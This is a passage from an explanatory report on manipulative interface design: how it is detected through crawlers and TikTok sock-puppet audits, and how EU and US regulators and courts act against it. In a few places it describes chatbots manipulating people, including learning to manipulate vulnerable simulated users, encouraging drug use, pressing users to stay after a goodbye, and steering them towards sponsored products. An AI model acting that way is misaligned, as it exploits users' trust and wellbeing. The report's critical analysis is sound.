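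Experiments with real participants avoid that problem. In the experiment with the barking dog, Poonsiriwong and colleagues placed the manipulative replies at the same turns for everyone, so that they could compare how people acted after the same kind of pressure. They added neutral choices so that people wouldn't guess that every choice followed a trick. A language model wrote the replies live and could fail to produce the planned manipulation, so the researchers had to check that it appeared. An experiment like this takes far more work than a benchmark, and they tested 150 people, while Yue and colleagues generated 13,000 conversations.

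### Crawlers and classifiers for websites

For the 2019 survey *Dark Patterns at Scale*, software collected text from shopping sites, and people decided which passages were deceptive. This method worked well for countdown messages and refusal options worded to shame users, but not for tricks that depend on colour or layout. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026), a study of regulators' views on detection tools, describes a later tool, AidUI, that combines image recognition with text analysis. Many newer tools give a screenshot or the page's code to a language model.

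*When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) presents UMBRA, a specialised tool that checks cookie banners for 19 patterns. It finds the banner on a page, extracts the text and everything the user can click, translates the text into English if necessary, and tests for each pattern in turn. Its accuracy reaches 99% for some patterns, but accuracy alone can be misleading when a pattern is rare. If only 1% of banners contain a pattern, a tool that never reports it is 99% accurate.

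Rare patterns also make false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a crawler collects 10,000 pages, of which 10% are deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of the deceptive pages but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 900 of the 1,000 deceptive pages and 450 of the 9,000 fair ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. Anyone who simply counted flags would also conclude that 13.5% of the pages were deceptive. Researchers who know the detector's error rates can correct that total:

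true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is correct. The correction doesn't show which 450 pages are fair, so someone still has to check a page before accusing its owner.

Published scores can overstate how reliable a detector's flags will be when deceptive pages are rarer than in the test. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Pandey, 2026) tested a detector on 2,100 pages, half of them deceptive. It caught 88% of the deceptive pages, and 91% of its flags were right. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged nearly 9% of the fair pages. If only 1,000 of 10,000 pages were deceptive, the same detector would flag 880 deceptive pages and about 780 fair ones, so only 53% of its flags would be right.

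Pandey's detector opens each page in an automated browser and measures features such as a close button with less than 30% opacity or a task that takes more than three extra clicks. Its false alarms were often assertive but legitimate pop-ups and cookie banners. It missed tricks that appear only several clicks into a site, behind a paywall, or purely in the graphics. Zinke-Wehlmann's 2026 review in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* covered 28 studies and similarly found that most detection tools can't follow a page as it responds to the user. These tools may therefore miss a subscription that is hard to cancel, even if they check the sign-up page thoroughly.

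The choice of sites also limits what a crawl can show. To collect real examples for their tests of software agents, Cuvin and colleagues started from sites known to use dark patterns and followed links up to three steps away. A language model picked out suspicious pages, and people checked them. This method finds examples efficiently, but it can't show how common dark patterns are on the web. Similarly, the audit of shop components written by language models couldn't show how many deceptive components reach real customers.

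### Sock-puppet audits of feeds

Researchers test personalised feeds with sock-puppet audits, in which artificial accounts follow a script. A crawler can't collect these feeds, because they depend on who is watching. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes the usual steps: choose a question, design user profiles and actions to answer it, run the accounts, and analyse what the platform shows them.

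In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), most accounts first watched 25 videos that matched an assigned interest. Starting a day later, they used TikTok's "For You" feed over 15 days, skipping irrelevant videos after one or two seconds. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers created copies of accounts, each with the same history, so they could use a control such as "Not Interested" on one copy and compare it with the others.

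If two scripted accounts differ only in what they watched, and their feeds diverge by more than chance would explain, the watching caused the difference. This is strong evidence about how the feed responds, but it can't show how many people behave like the script or how the videos affect them.

### Amnesty International's tests of TikTok

Amnesty International has used this method to study what TikTok shows teenagers who seem sad. Its 2023 study used accounts in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. EDRi's *TikTok's 'For You' feed risks pushing children and young people* reports that, within 3 to 20 minutes of starting the manual tests, more than half of the videos concerned mental health struggles.

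Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports a second study, in France. For three to four hours in total, a researcher ran three accounts registered to 13-year-olds, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping everything else. Sad videos appeared on all three accounts within the first five minutes, before the researcher signalled any interest. After 15 to 20 minutes, nearly every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Videos expressing suicidal thoughts appeared on two accounts within 45 minutes and on the third within three hours.

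The researchers then used one account's watch history to set up automated accounts. Each new account watched the first 150 to 393 videos from that history, playing each video for as long as the original account had. After a 30-minute pause, the software collected 201 recommendations without sending TikTok data on whether they were watched or skipped, so that collecting them wouldn't change the feed. The researchers ran two accounts for each of five lengths of history and compared them with accounts that had watched only harmless videos.

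When sad videos made up 4.9% of the viewing history, they made up almost 13% of the recommendations. That share rose to 16% when sad videos made up 7.6% of the history. Recommendations of videos about self-harm also rose with viewing, but less strongly.

Personalisation can't explain all of the jump from 4.9% to 13%, because the manual accounts got sad videos before showing any preference. The rise across the five histories is better evidence, though with 402 videos at each point, the difference between 13% and 16% could be due to chance. The automated feeds were also much milder than the manual ones. Amnesty suggests that some of the original videos had disappeared, and that a real user's phone may send TikTok more information.

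TikTok did not comment on these findings before publication, but it had answered earlier questions from Amnesty International in letters quoted in the organization's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025). TikTok rejected the claim that its app is inherently addictive and pointed to measures such as a default 60-minute limit for under-18s, which they can extend with a passcode. It said it uses machine learning to avoid showing series of similar videos that could be harmful if watched repeatedly. It called the idea that it uses people's emotional state to recommend videos "a mischaracterization of how our platform works".

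That last point may be literally true and still not address Amnesty's criticism, because a ranker that responds to watch time can fill a sad teenager's feed with sad videos without estimating their mood. The manual tests are better evidence against TikTok's claim that it breaks up runs of such videos, since Amnesty saw no sign of this in hours of scrolling.

A stronger objection is that few teenagers watch every sad video twice and skip everything else, and Amnesty accepts that its script is not fully representative. Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025) reports that TikTok made a broader complaint about a different audit, saying that Global Witness's test of political content used "flawed methodology". An unusual script is a fair way to test whether a safeguard works in the cases it is meant for, but it gives a poor estimate of what a typical 13-year-old sees.

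### Why audits are hard to repeat

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat audits from several years earlier. TikTok's site had changed so much that the work took about nine person-months. Watch time had the strongest effect on the feed in the new tests, whereas one of the original studies had found that following an account did. Using a different measure of the difference between two feeds could also reverse a finding.

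TikTok's algorithm may have changed in the meantime, or TikTok may not have registered some of the bots' actions. Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' data from TikTok and found that the recommender may have ignored some of the bots' likes and follows. On the website, following didn't seem to work even for people's ordinary accounts. Amnesty similarly found that 10 to 15% of the videos its automated accounts had watched were missing from TikTok's records, and it left those videos out of its calculations. An audit that doesn't check the records may report that an action has no effect when the platform never registered it.

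### Data donated by users

Data donation lets researchers study the behaviour of real users instead of scripted behaviour. European law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and volunteers can pass that copy on to researchers. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a study that used data from 347 TikTok users, and a later analysis of the same data that found 30 to 50% of recommendations were personalised.

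TikTok's files list each video and when the user started it, but not how long they watched. Researchers estimate viewing time from the gap before the next video, as *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes. If one video starts at 8:00:00 and the next at 8:00:40, the user probably watched the first for 40 seconds, unless they had put the phone down.

Few people invited to donate their data complete the process. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok data. Of these, 430 signed up, but 203 of them dropped out, leaving 227, or 14% of those invited. People who worry about privacy or are embarrassed by what they watch may be especially likely to drop out, and losing those who are embarrassed could matter a lot in a study of compulsive use.

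Donated data shows what people watched, but not what would have happened if they had behaved differently. If someone's feed becomes sadder, the algorithm may have pushed sad videos, or the person may have had a bad month and looked for them.

### Access to the platforms' own data

Platforms hold better data than either method provides. TikTok told Amnesty that researchers in the United States and Europe can apply to study public data about its content and accounts. Mosnar and colleagues point out that data from such research interfaces describes the content on a platform, not how the algorithm behaves.

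Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a regulator request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, such as harm to children. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A team could request data on what TikTok recommended to a random sample of French teenagers, which would address the main weakness of both sock puppets and volunteers, that they may not represent typical users.

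The TikTok studies described here relied instead on test accounts and donated files, and several of them predate the rules. The older legal right to a copy of one's personal data has been more useful for these studies. Users obtained the histories they donated through it, and Mosnar and colleagues used it to find out what TikTok had recorded about their bots.

### Slow effects and differences between users

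Some of the harm that worries researchers takes longer to develop than these tests last. DarkBench scores one reply, CogManip covers four turns, and the longest of these TikTok audits lasted 15 days. Maëlle, an 18-year-old whom Amnesty International interviewed, joined TikTok in early 2021 after other pupils had bullied her. She found it entertaining at first, but a recurring song about the singer's dark moments gradually drew her towards sadder videos. A test account that seeks out sad videos from its first minute can't reproduce that process or show how the videos affect a viewer's mood.

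Large harms to a few people can also be hard to see in an average. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users lose an hour of sleep a night because of a new feed, and the rest are unaffected. The average loss is 72 seconds a night, which most studies would miss. The same problem arises with the chatbots that learned to manipulate only the most susceptible 2% of simulated users.

To detect such effects, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, recording what the feed or chatbot showed them and repeatedly asking how they were. TikTok's data files could supply only part of the record, since they go back just 180 days. Researchers would also need to vary the feed at random, as the six-month ranking experiments did, because a low mood can be a cause of watching sad videos as well as a result. And they would have to recruit enough people at risk to analyse them separately, while making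 sure the study didn't harm them.

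## How regulators find and act against manipulative design

A researcher can show that a feed recommends more sad videos to an account that watches them. To make the company change that feed, a regulator must also show that it broke a particular rule, with evidence that survives a legal challenge. The European Union has the broadest rules on manipulative design, and its executive, the European Commission, enforces some of them directly. In the United States, most action comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and from state laws and private lawsuits.

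### From a suspicious page to a legal case

Suppose a shop claims on its website that only two kettles are left. A screenshot proves that the claim appeared. If the page's code picks the number at random, investigators can also show that the claim is false. But if the number comes from the shop's server, they need the stock records, which only the shop has.

*What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* draws on interviews with nine people who work in or alongside European regulators, mostly at consumer and data protection agencies. Investigators often begin with a sweep, in which people or software check many sites for something specific, such as countdown timers. Complaints, press reports and a company's size help them decide which sites to pursue. They can then send written demands, question staff or inspect offices without warning. One interviewee also mentioned consumer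 surveys and laboratory tests that measure bodily signs of stress.

Lawyers then have to match the evidence to a law. The term "dark pattern" is rarely useful at this stage, because an agency can't fine a company for a practice that appears only in a researcher's list. If the case is sound, agencies often write to smaller businesses first and fine them only if they don't comply. Some agencies check again later, since a company may bring back the old design a year afterwards.

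Very few suspicious sites get this far. One official said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". At the 11.1% rate found in the 2019 crawl, a sweep of 10,000 shops would turn up 1,110 with deceptive patterns. An agency must choose among them, and in some countries it must be able to show it chose fairly. The official worried that agencies might pursue certain practices simply because software to detect them is easier to build.

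### What regulators want from automated detection

The interviewees mostly wanted software to help with screening and record-keeping. Their agencies already used it to take screenshots, record the time and search earlier cases. None thought a tool could establish a violation by itself.

Interviewees had mixed opinions of language models. One official was surprised that a model found more possible dark patterns than the staff had, and considered many of its suggestions useful. Another interviewee's agency found it hard to accept such output without checking it, and one tool had wrongly reported that information was missing. Agencies also worry about sending confidential material to a commercial model, and about defending a result in court if nobody can explain how the software reached it.

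Many research tools don't suit regulators' work well. They look for a wide range of patterns, while agencies usually run campaigns against one or two practices that clearly break a law. The tools often don't record when they collected a page, which an agency needs to prove. Companies can also block visits from government internet addresses, or move a deception from the page to the server, where a crawler can't detect it.

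The researchers interviewed nine people, whom they found partly through personal contacts, so the sample can't represent every European agency. Language models have improved a lot since the interviews took place in early 2025, but better models would not remove the main obstacles. For example, a model that read web pages perfectly still couldn't find out how many kettles a seller has in its warehouse.

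### The Digital Services Act's rules on design

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article has large gaps. It excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, and it applies only to platforms, which distribute content or offers from other people, so it does not cover a shop that sells only its own kettles.

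Articles 34 and 35 apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks from their design, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must consider the effect of their recommender systems. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as changing the interface or the ranking.

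These duties make it easier to bring a case about a feed. Under Article 25, the Commission must show that an interface deceives people or impairs their choices. Under Articles 34 and 35, it can succeed by showing that a company overlooked a serious risk or relied on safeguards that don't work. It doesn't have to prove that the feed harmed any particular teenager. The maximum fine for breaking any of the three articles is 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

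The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for three breaches. One was the deceptive design of the blue check mark. The mark had once shown that Twitter had verified who an account belonged to, but X sold it to anyone who paid, which the Commission found deceptive. X appealed. Two months earlier, the Commission had charged Meta over dark patterns on Facebook and Instagram, as PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* (2026) notes. That charge covered, among other things, the steps users had to take to report illegal content.

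### The cases against TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

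The Commission studied TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information. It also reviewed published research and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It concluded that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools and that parental controls took time and skill to set up. It wanted TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender.

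TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them, according to the title of Daher (2026), *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*.

The criticism of the screen-time tools seems reasonable. For example, users under 18 can get past TikTok's default 60-minute limit by entering a passcode. The Commission's claim that constant new content puts users' brains into "autopilot mode" is harder to judge, because its summary refers to scientific research without naming a study. The field experiments on ranked feeds did not test infinite scroll separately. TikTok's internal data may be better evidence, but it is not public.

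On 6 November 2026 the European Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It again faults TikTok's risk assessment and safeguards. Amnesty International found something similar with its test accounts, but the Commission, unlike Amnesty, can use TikTok's own records to check the company's claim that it breaks up runs of such videos.

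The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram on 10 July 2026. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission thinks Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The article calls the legal basis contestable and the decision largely strategic and symbolic. In *TikTok’s “addictive design” provisionally found to be a breach of the DSA* (2026), the law firm Slaughter and May raised the related question of where engagement ends and addiction begins.

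None of these three findings is a final decision or a fine. The Meta investigation began in May 2024, and the company can now defend itself before the Commission decides, as PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine* (2026) explains. The TikTok investigation began in February 2024 and took almost two years to produce the first finding on addictive design.

A case about a single feature can move much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos. By August, TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with a similar one, according to EEAS's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. Removing the rewards left the main app unchanged. TikTok has more reason to fight demands to make its main feed less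 engaging, because that change could cost it far more.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Unlike a directive, which each country writes into its own law, the new act would apply directly everywhere in the EU. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that enforcement is the main reason for this change, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

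Article 10 extends the wording of the Digital Services Act to every trader with an online interface, including shops that sell their own goods. The proposal also blacklists practices that are always unfair. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports ten entries, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also lists fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse.

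| Part of the proposal | Rule | What an authority would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | No interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour | The likely effect on consumers |
| Blacklist | Ten practices banned in all circumstances | That the trader used one of them |
| Article 17 | An off switch for features designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use | That the feature is of this kind and users can't turn it off |

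The blacklist would help agencies most. An agency that found a pre-ticked insurance box wouldn't need to prove how many customers had overlooked it or what the designer had intended. The list would also cover boxes that a language model had added to a page without being asked. Agencies would still need more evidence than a screenshot for some entries, such as claims of low stock, which are banned only if they are false.

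For infringements that affect much of the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, cites official data that problematic digital practices cost consumers €10.3 billion a year. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission expects its measures to prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year. The second figure includes the value of lost time, which may be why it is larger than the estimated losses. Kitson also quotes the claim that 97% of popular platforms use dark patterns. That figure isn't comparable with the 11.1% from the crawl of shopping sites, because it covers only the most popular services and was counted differently.

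The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. It would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the blog describes as a short time to make the required changes to so many interfaces.

### What critics say about the Digital Fairness Act

Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and some interactions with AI. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group EDRi, objects that an off switch leaves users to disable the features themselves. She expects confusing settings like those for cookies.

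The default could matter a great deal. If 90% of users leave every setting as they found it, an off switch would stop autoplay for at most 10% of users, while an off-by-default rule would stop it for at least 90%. Some of the 90% like autoplay and would have to turn it back on, but that takes little effort if the switch is easy to find. The Commission's position is also hard to reconcile with its case against Meta, in which it wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default.

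In the Commission's public consultation, 58% of respondents wanted addictive features off by default for everyone and 78% wanted this for minors, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action*. More than 7,500 people and organisations chose to take part, so they may care more about the subject than most Europeans do.

Scholars disagree about how far the proposal protects vulnerable people. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make people vulnerable. But it covers only circumstances grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that ordinary tiredness, loneliness or money trouble can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Someone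 with ordinary loneliness might not qualify, even though a companion app could exploit it.

The proposal also bans advertising based on profiling if it targets minors or uses sensitive data, such as health data. In its assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, the article on advertising contains no such ban. A feed that shows more investment adverts to someone who has fallen for a scam might therefore remain lawful under that article.

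In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments, the law professor Christoph Busch calls the proposal the largest reform of European consumer law in 20 years. He likes the rule that a free trial becomes a paid subscription only if the customer confirms it when the trial ends. But the rule covers only free trials, so a company might avoid it by charging one euro for the trial.

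Busch also praises the rules on AI shopping agents, which are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal gives consumers strong protection when an AI agent acts for them. One difficulty is that Article 10 refers to deceiving or manipulating *consumers*, and a consumer may never see the page where a pre-ticked box misleads their agent. A court could decide that misleading the agent distorts the consumer's economic behaviour, but a shop could argue that the consumer chose an unreliable agent.

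It is also unclear who should pay when the agent favours a sponsor. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and rules requiring them to act like fiduciaries, who must put a client's interests first, as a trustee does, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. That duty would cover an agent that took a commission to recommend a worse tent, but it would be harder to apply to one that bought the worse tent because of a misleading page.

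### Amazon Prime and American subscription cases

The largest American case about deceptive design concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had signed up millions of people without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. Amazon's staff called the online cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. According to the complaint, people using it faced four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

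The FTC relied on a 2010 law about online subscriptions, which requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly before they take payment details, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting some customers' payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. The other main allegations went to trial, but Amazon settled within days without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the cancellation process was unlawful.

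Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each. It also agreed to show a clear button for declining Prime and to make cancelling easy. The total was about 0.4% of Amazon's 2024 revenue. The maximum fine in the EU's proposal, 6% of revenue, would have been about $38 billion, though regulators seldom impose the maximum.

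European authorities had addressed the same problem through talks with Amazon, which in 2022 let European customers cancel Prime in two clicks. The change came three years before the American settlement, but European customers received no refunds from it.

The FTC has had less success with general rules. In 2024 it adopted a "click to cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The court did not rule that the requirement itself was unlawful. For now, the agency has to show how each company's sign-up and cancellation pages break the older law.

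### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in some circumstances. The ban applies only when the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

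The harm threshold probably excludes much of what researchers have measured. A chatbot that secretly steers readers towards sponsored books distorts their choices, but spending a few dollars on a bad book is hardly a significant harm. A companion chatbot that keeps someone chatting for an extra minute doesn't meet the threshold either. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in simulated users would be much more likely to meet it if a company released it.

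The ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so it can apply to manipulation that nobody planned, even though its text uses the word "purposefully". In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepts that a system can fall under the ban because it learned manipulative techniques in training, even if its provider did not intend this. That brings the law close to a standard of recklessness, under which a company is responsible for behaviour that it could have discovered and stopped.

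The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, sound and video, though lawmakers gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to do so. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, a realistic imitation of a real person or event, must disclose it.

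These duties could help someone like the man who believed a Meta chatbot was a real woman. They would do less for most users of companion chatbots, who already know they are talking to software.

### Investigations and laws on companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protect children and teenagers from harm by companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop characters and how they test for harm before and after release. Such an order gathers information and does not accuse a company of breaking the law. The answers could show whether companies reward their chatbots for keeping people talking, which outsiders don't know.

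California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. Operators must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must take steps against sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

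An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. The version that passed is easier to enforce because anyone can check whether a reminder appears after three hours. Between reminders, though, a companion could still plead with users to stay without breaking that rule.

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had not checked users' ages. The decision was about data protection, although it is sometimes cited as action against manipulative companions. The authority did not have to decide whether Replika exploited users' feelings.

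The EU's KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would address those feelings more directly. This act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). Under the KIDS Act, providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

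Roeingh gives the example of a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Over weeks or months, such messages may teach the child to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. He doubts that providers can tell in advance where comfort turns into dependency, especially since the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. He also notes that the article doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot warm and agreeable without anyone designing a "friend".

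The proposal would also stop these chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. The restriction could weaken a false sense of friendship. The exception is sensible because a chatbot without access to an earlier conversation about suicide could miss an important warning. But a company would then have to keep some conversations and decide which parts matter for safety, so the rule would protect privacy less than it first seems to.

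### Lawsuits over harm from chatbots

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They allege that ChatGPT is a defective product, that OpenAI designed it to encourage emotional dependence, and that the company released GPT-4o without enough safety testing. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

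Both sides can cite the same long record of conversations. The number of referrals matters, but it doesn't establish what the other messages encouraged. Disturbing messages alone can't establish what would have happened without them, because the court has to decide about one person, for whom there is no comparison group.

Megan Garcia brought such claims in Florida in 2024, suing Character.AI's maker and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death or whether its design was defective.

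Lawsuits like these can force companies to hand over design documents and test results. But they begin only after someone has been seriously harmed, and settlements often keep the evidence private. They also work poorly for small harms to many people, because hardly anyone would sue over an hour of lost sleep.

### Whether broad rules are justified

Patrick Grady of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". He argues in a statement by ITIF (2026) that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He adds that if anything that leads to "excessive" use is addictive, the category might also include books and television.

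He is right that heavy use isn't the same as an illness, and the Commission weakens its case by relying on the language of addiction. But consumer law doesn't normally require a medical diagnosis. A subscription trap harms healthy people, and a feed can likewise keep them awake an hour longer than they intended. The comparison with books is weaker. A novel can keep a reader up all night, but it can't detect that she is about to stop and change the next chapter in response. Television is a closer comparison, especially streaming with autoplay. For authorities to apply the proposal consistently, it would need to specify which engaging features it covers.

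The technology industry mainly objects that the EU already has enough rules. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025) argues that existing laws address manipulative design, false urgency and addictive features, so authorities should enforce them instead of adding another. CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the finished proposal. Apple, Google and TikTok also took this position in the public consultation, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

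The laws overlap, so a misleading button could fall under consumer law, data protection law or the Digital Services Act, and different authorities enforce each of them. The proposal is meant to limit this problem by letting more specific laws take precedence where they conflict with it. Even so, a small company may need a lawyer to find out which rule applies to its cookie banner.

Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design but points out that such designs have kept spreading. The interviews with practitioners support her case for a blacklist. Officials said they could act most easily where the law clearly names a practice or courts have already ruled on it, and that vague duties left them unsure whether they could win. This is a good argument for listing familiar tricks, but a weaker one for a general ban on manipulation, which would give officials another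 broad phrase to interpret.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue for broad rules in *Digital Fairness Act* because manipulative and addictive patterns follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, companies will replace each banned trick with another that has the same effect. Generative AI makes this more likely because it can produce a new version of a page in seconds. The Commission could add new patterns to the blacklist without a new law, which would help, but it would still have to notice them first. A general ban is useful mainly because it covers new patterns until the Commission blacklists them.

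### Whether the law can reach slow effects

It is much harder to write a rule for harm that builds up over hundreds of ordinary sessions than for a pre-ticked box, which does its harm in one purchase and which an inspector can photograph. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a teaser after a goodbye kept people chatting for 82 seconds longer than a neutral farewell. Twice a day for a year, that would add up to nearly 17 hours. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts that long, but even if it did, a rule that covered only single conversations would miss the harm.

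The laws cover gradual harm to some extent. The preamble to the AI Act mentions harms that may accumulate over time, so a company can't escape the ban just because each message was harmless. But an authority would have to show that the accumulated harm was significant and that the system's techniques had caused it. The company behind a companion chatbot could reply that a lonely user would have spent the hours on something else if they hadn't spent them with the chatbot.

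The risk duties in the Digital Services Act are better suited to slow effects. The company itself has to look for the risk, and the Commission can ask why it ignored signs such as frequent use at night. But the duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so most companion apps are probably not covered. The KIDS Act, which would protect only minors, would require chatbot providers to assess risks before release and, except for the smallest companies, to keep monitoring them afterwards.

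Companies could produce much better evidence than regulators have now. They already run A/B tests, usually to increase engagement. A regulator could ask a platform to turn off infinite scroll for a random group of consenting adults for six months, then compare their sleep, night-time use and satisfaction with those of other users. The same kind of test would work for a companion chatbot, using a version that doesn't try to keep users talking after they say goodbye. The company would have to report results for its heaviest users separately, because the average could hide effects on that group.
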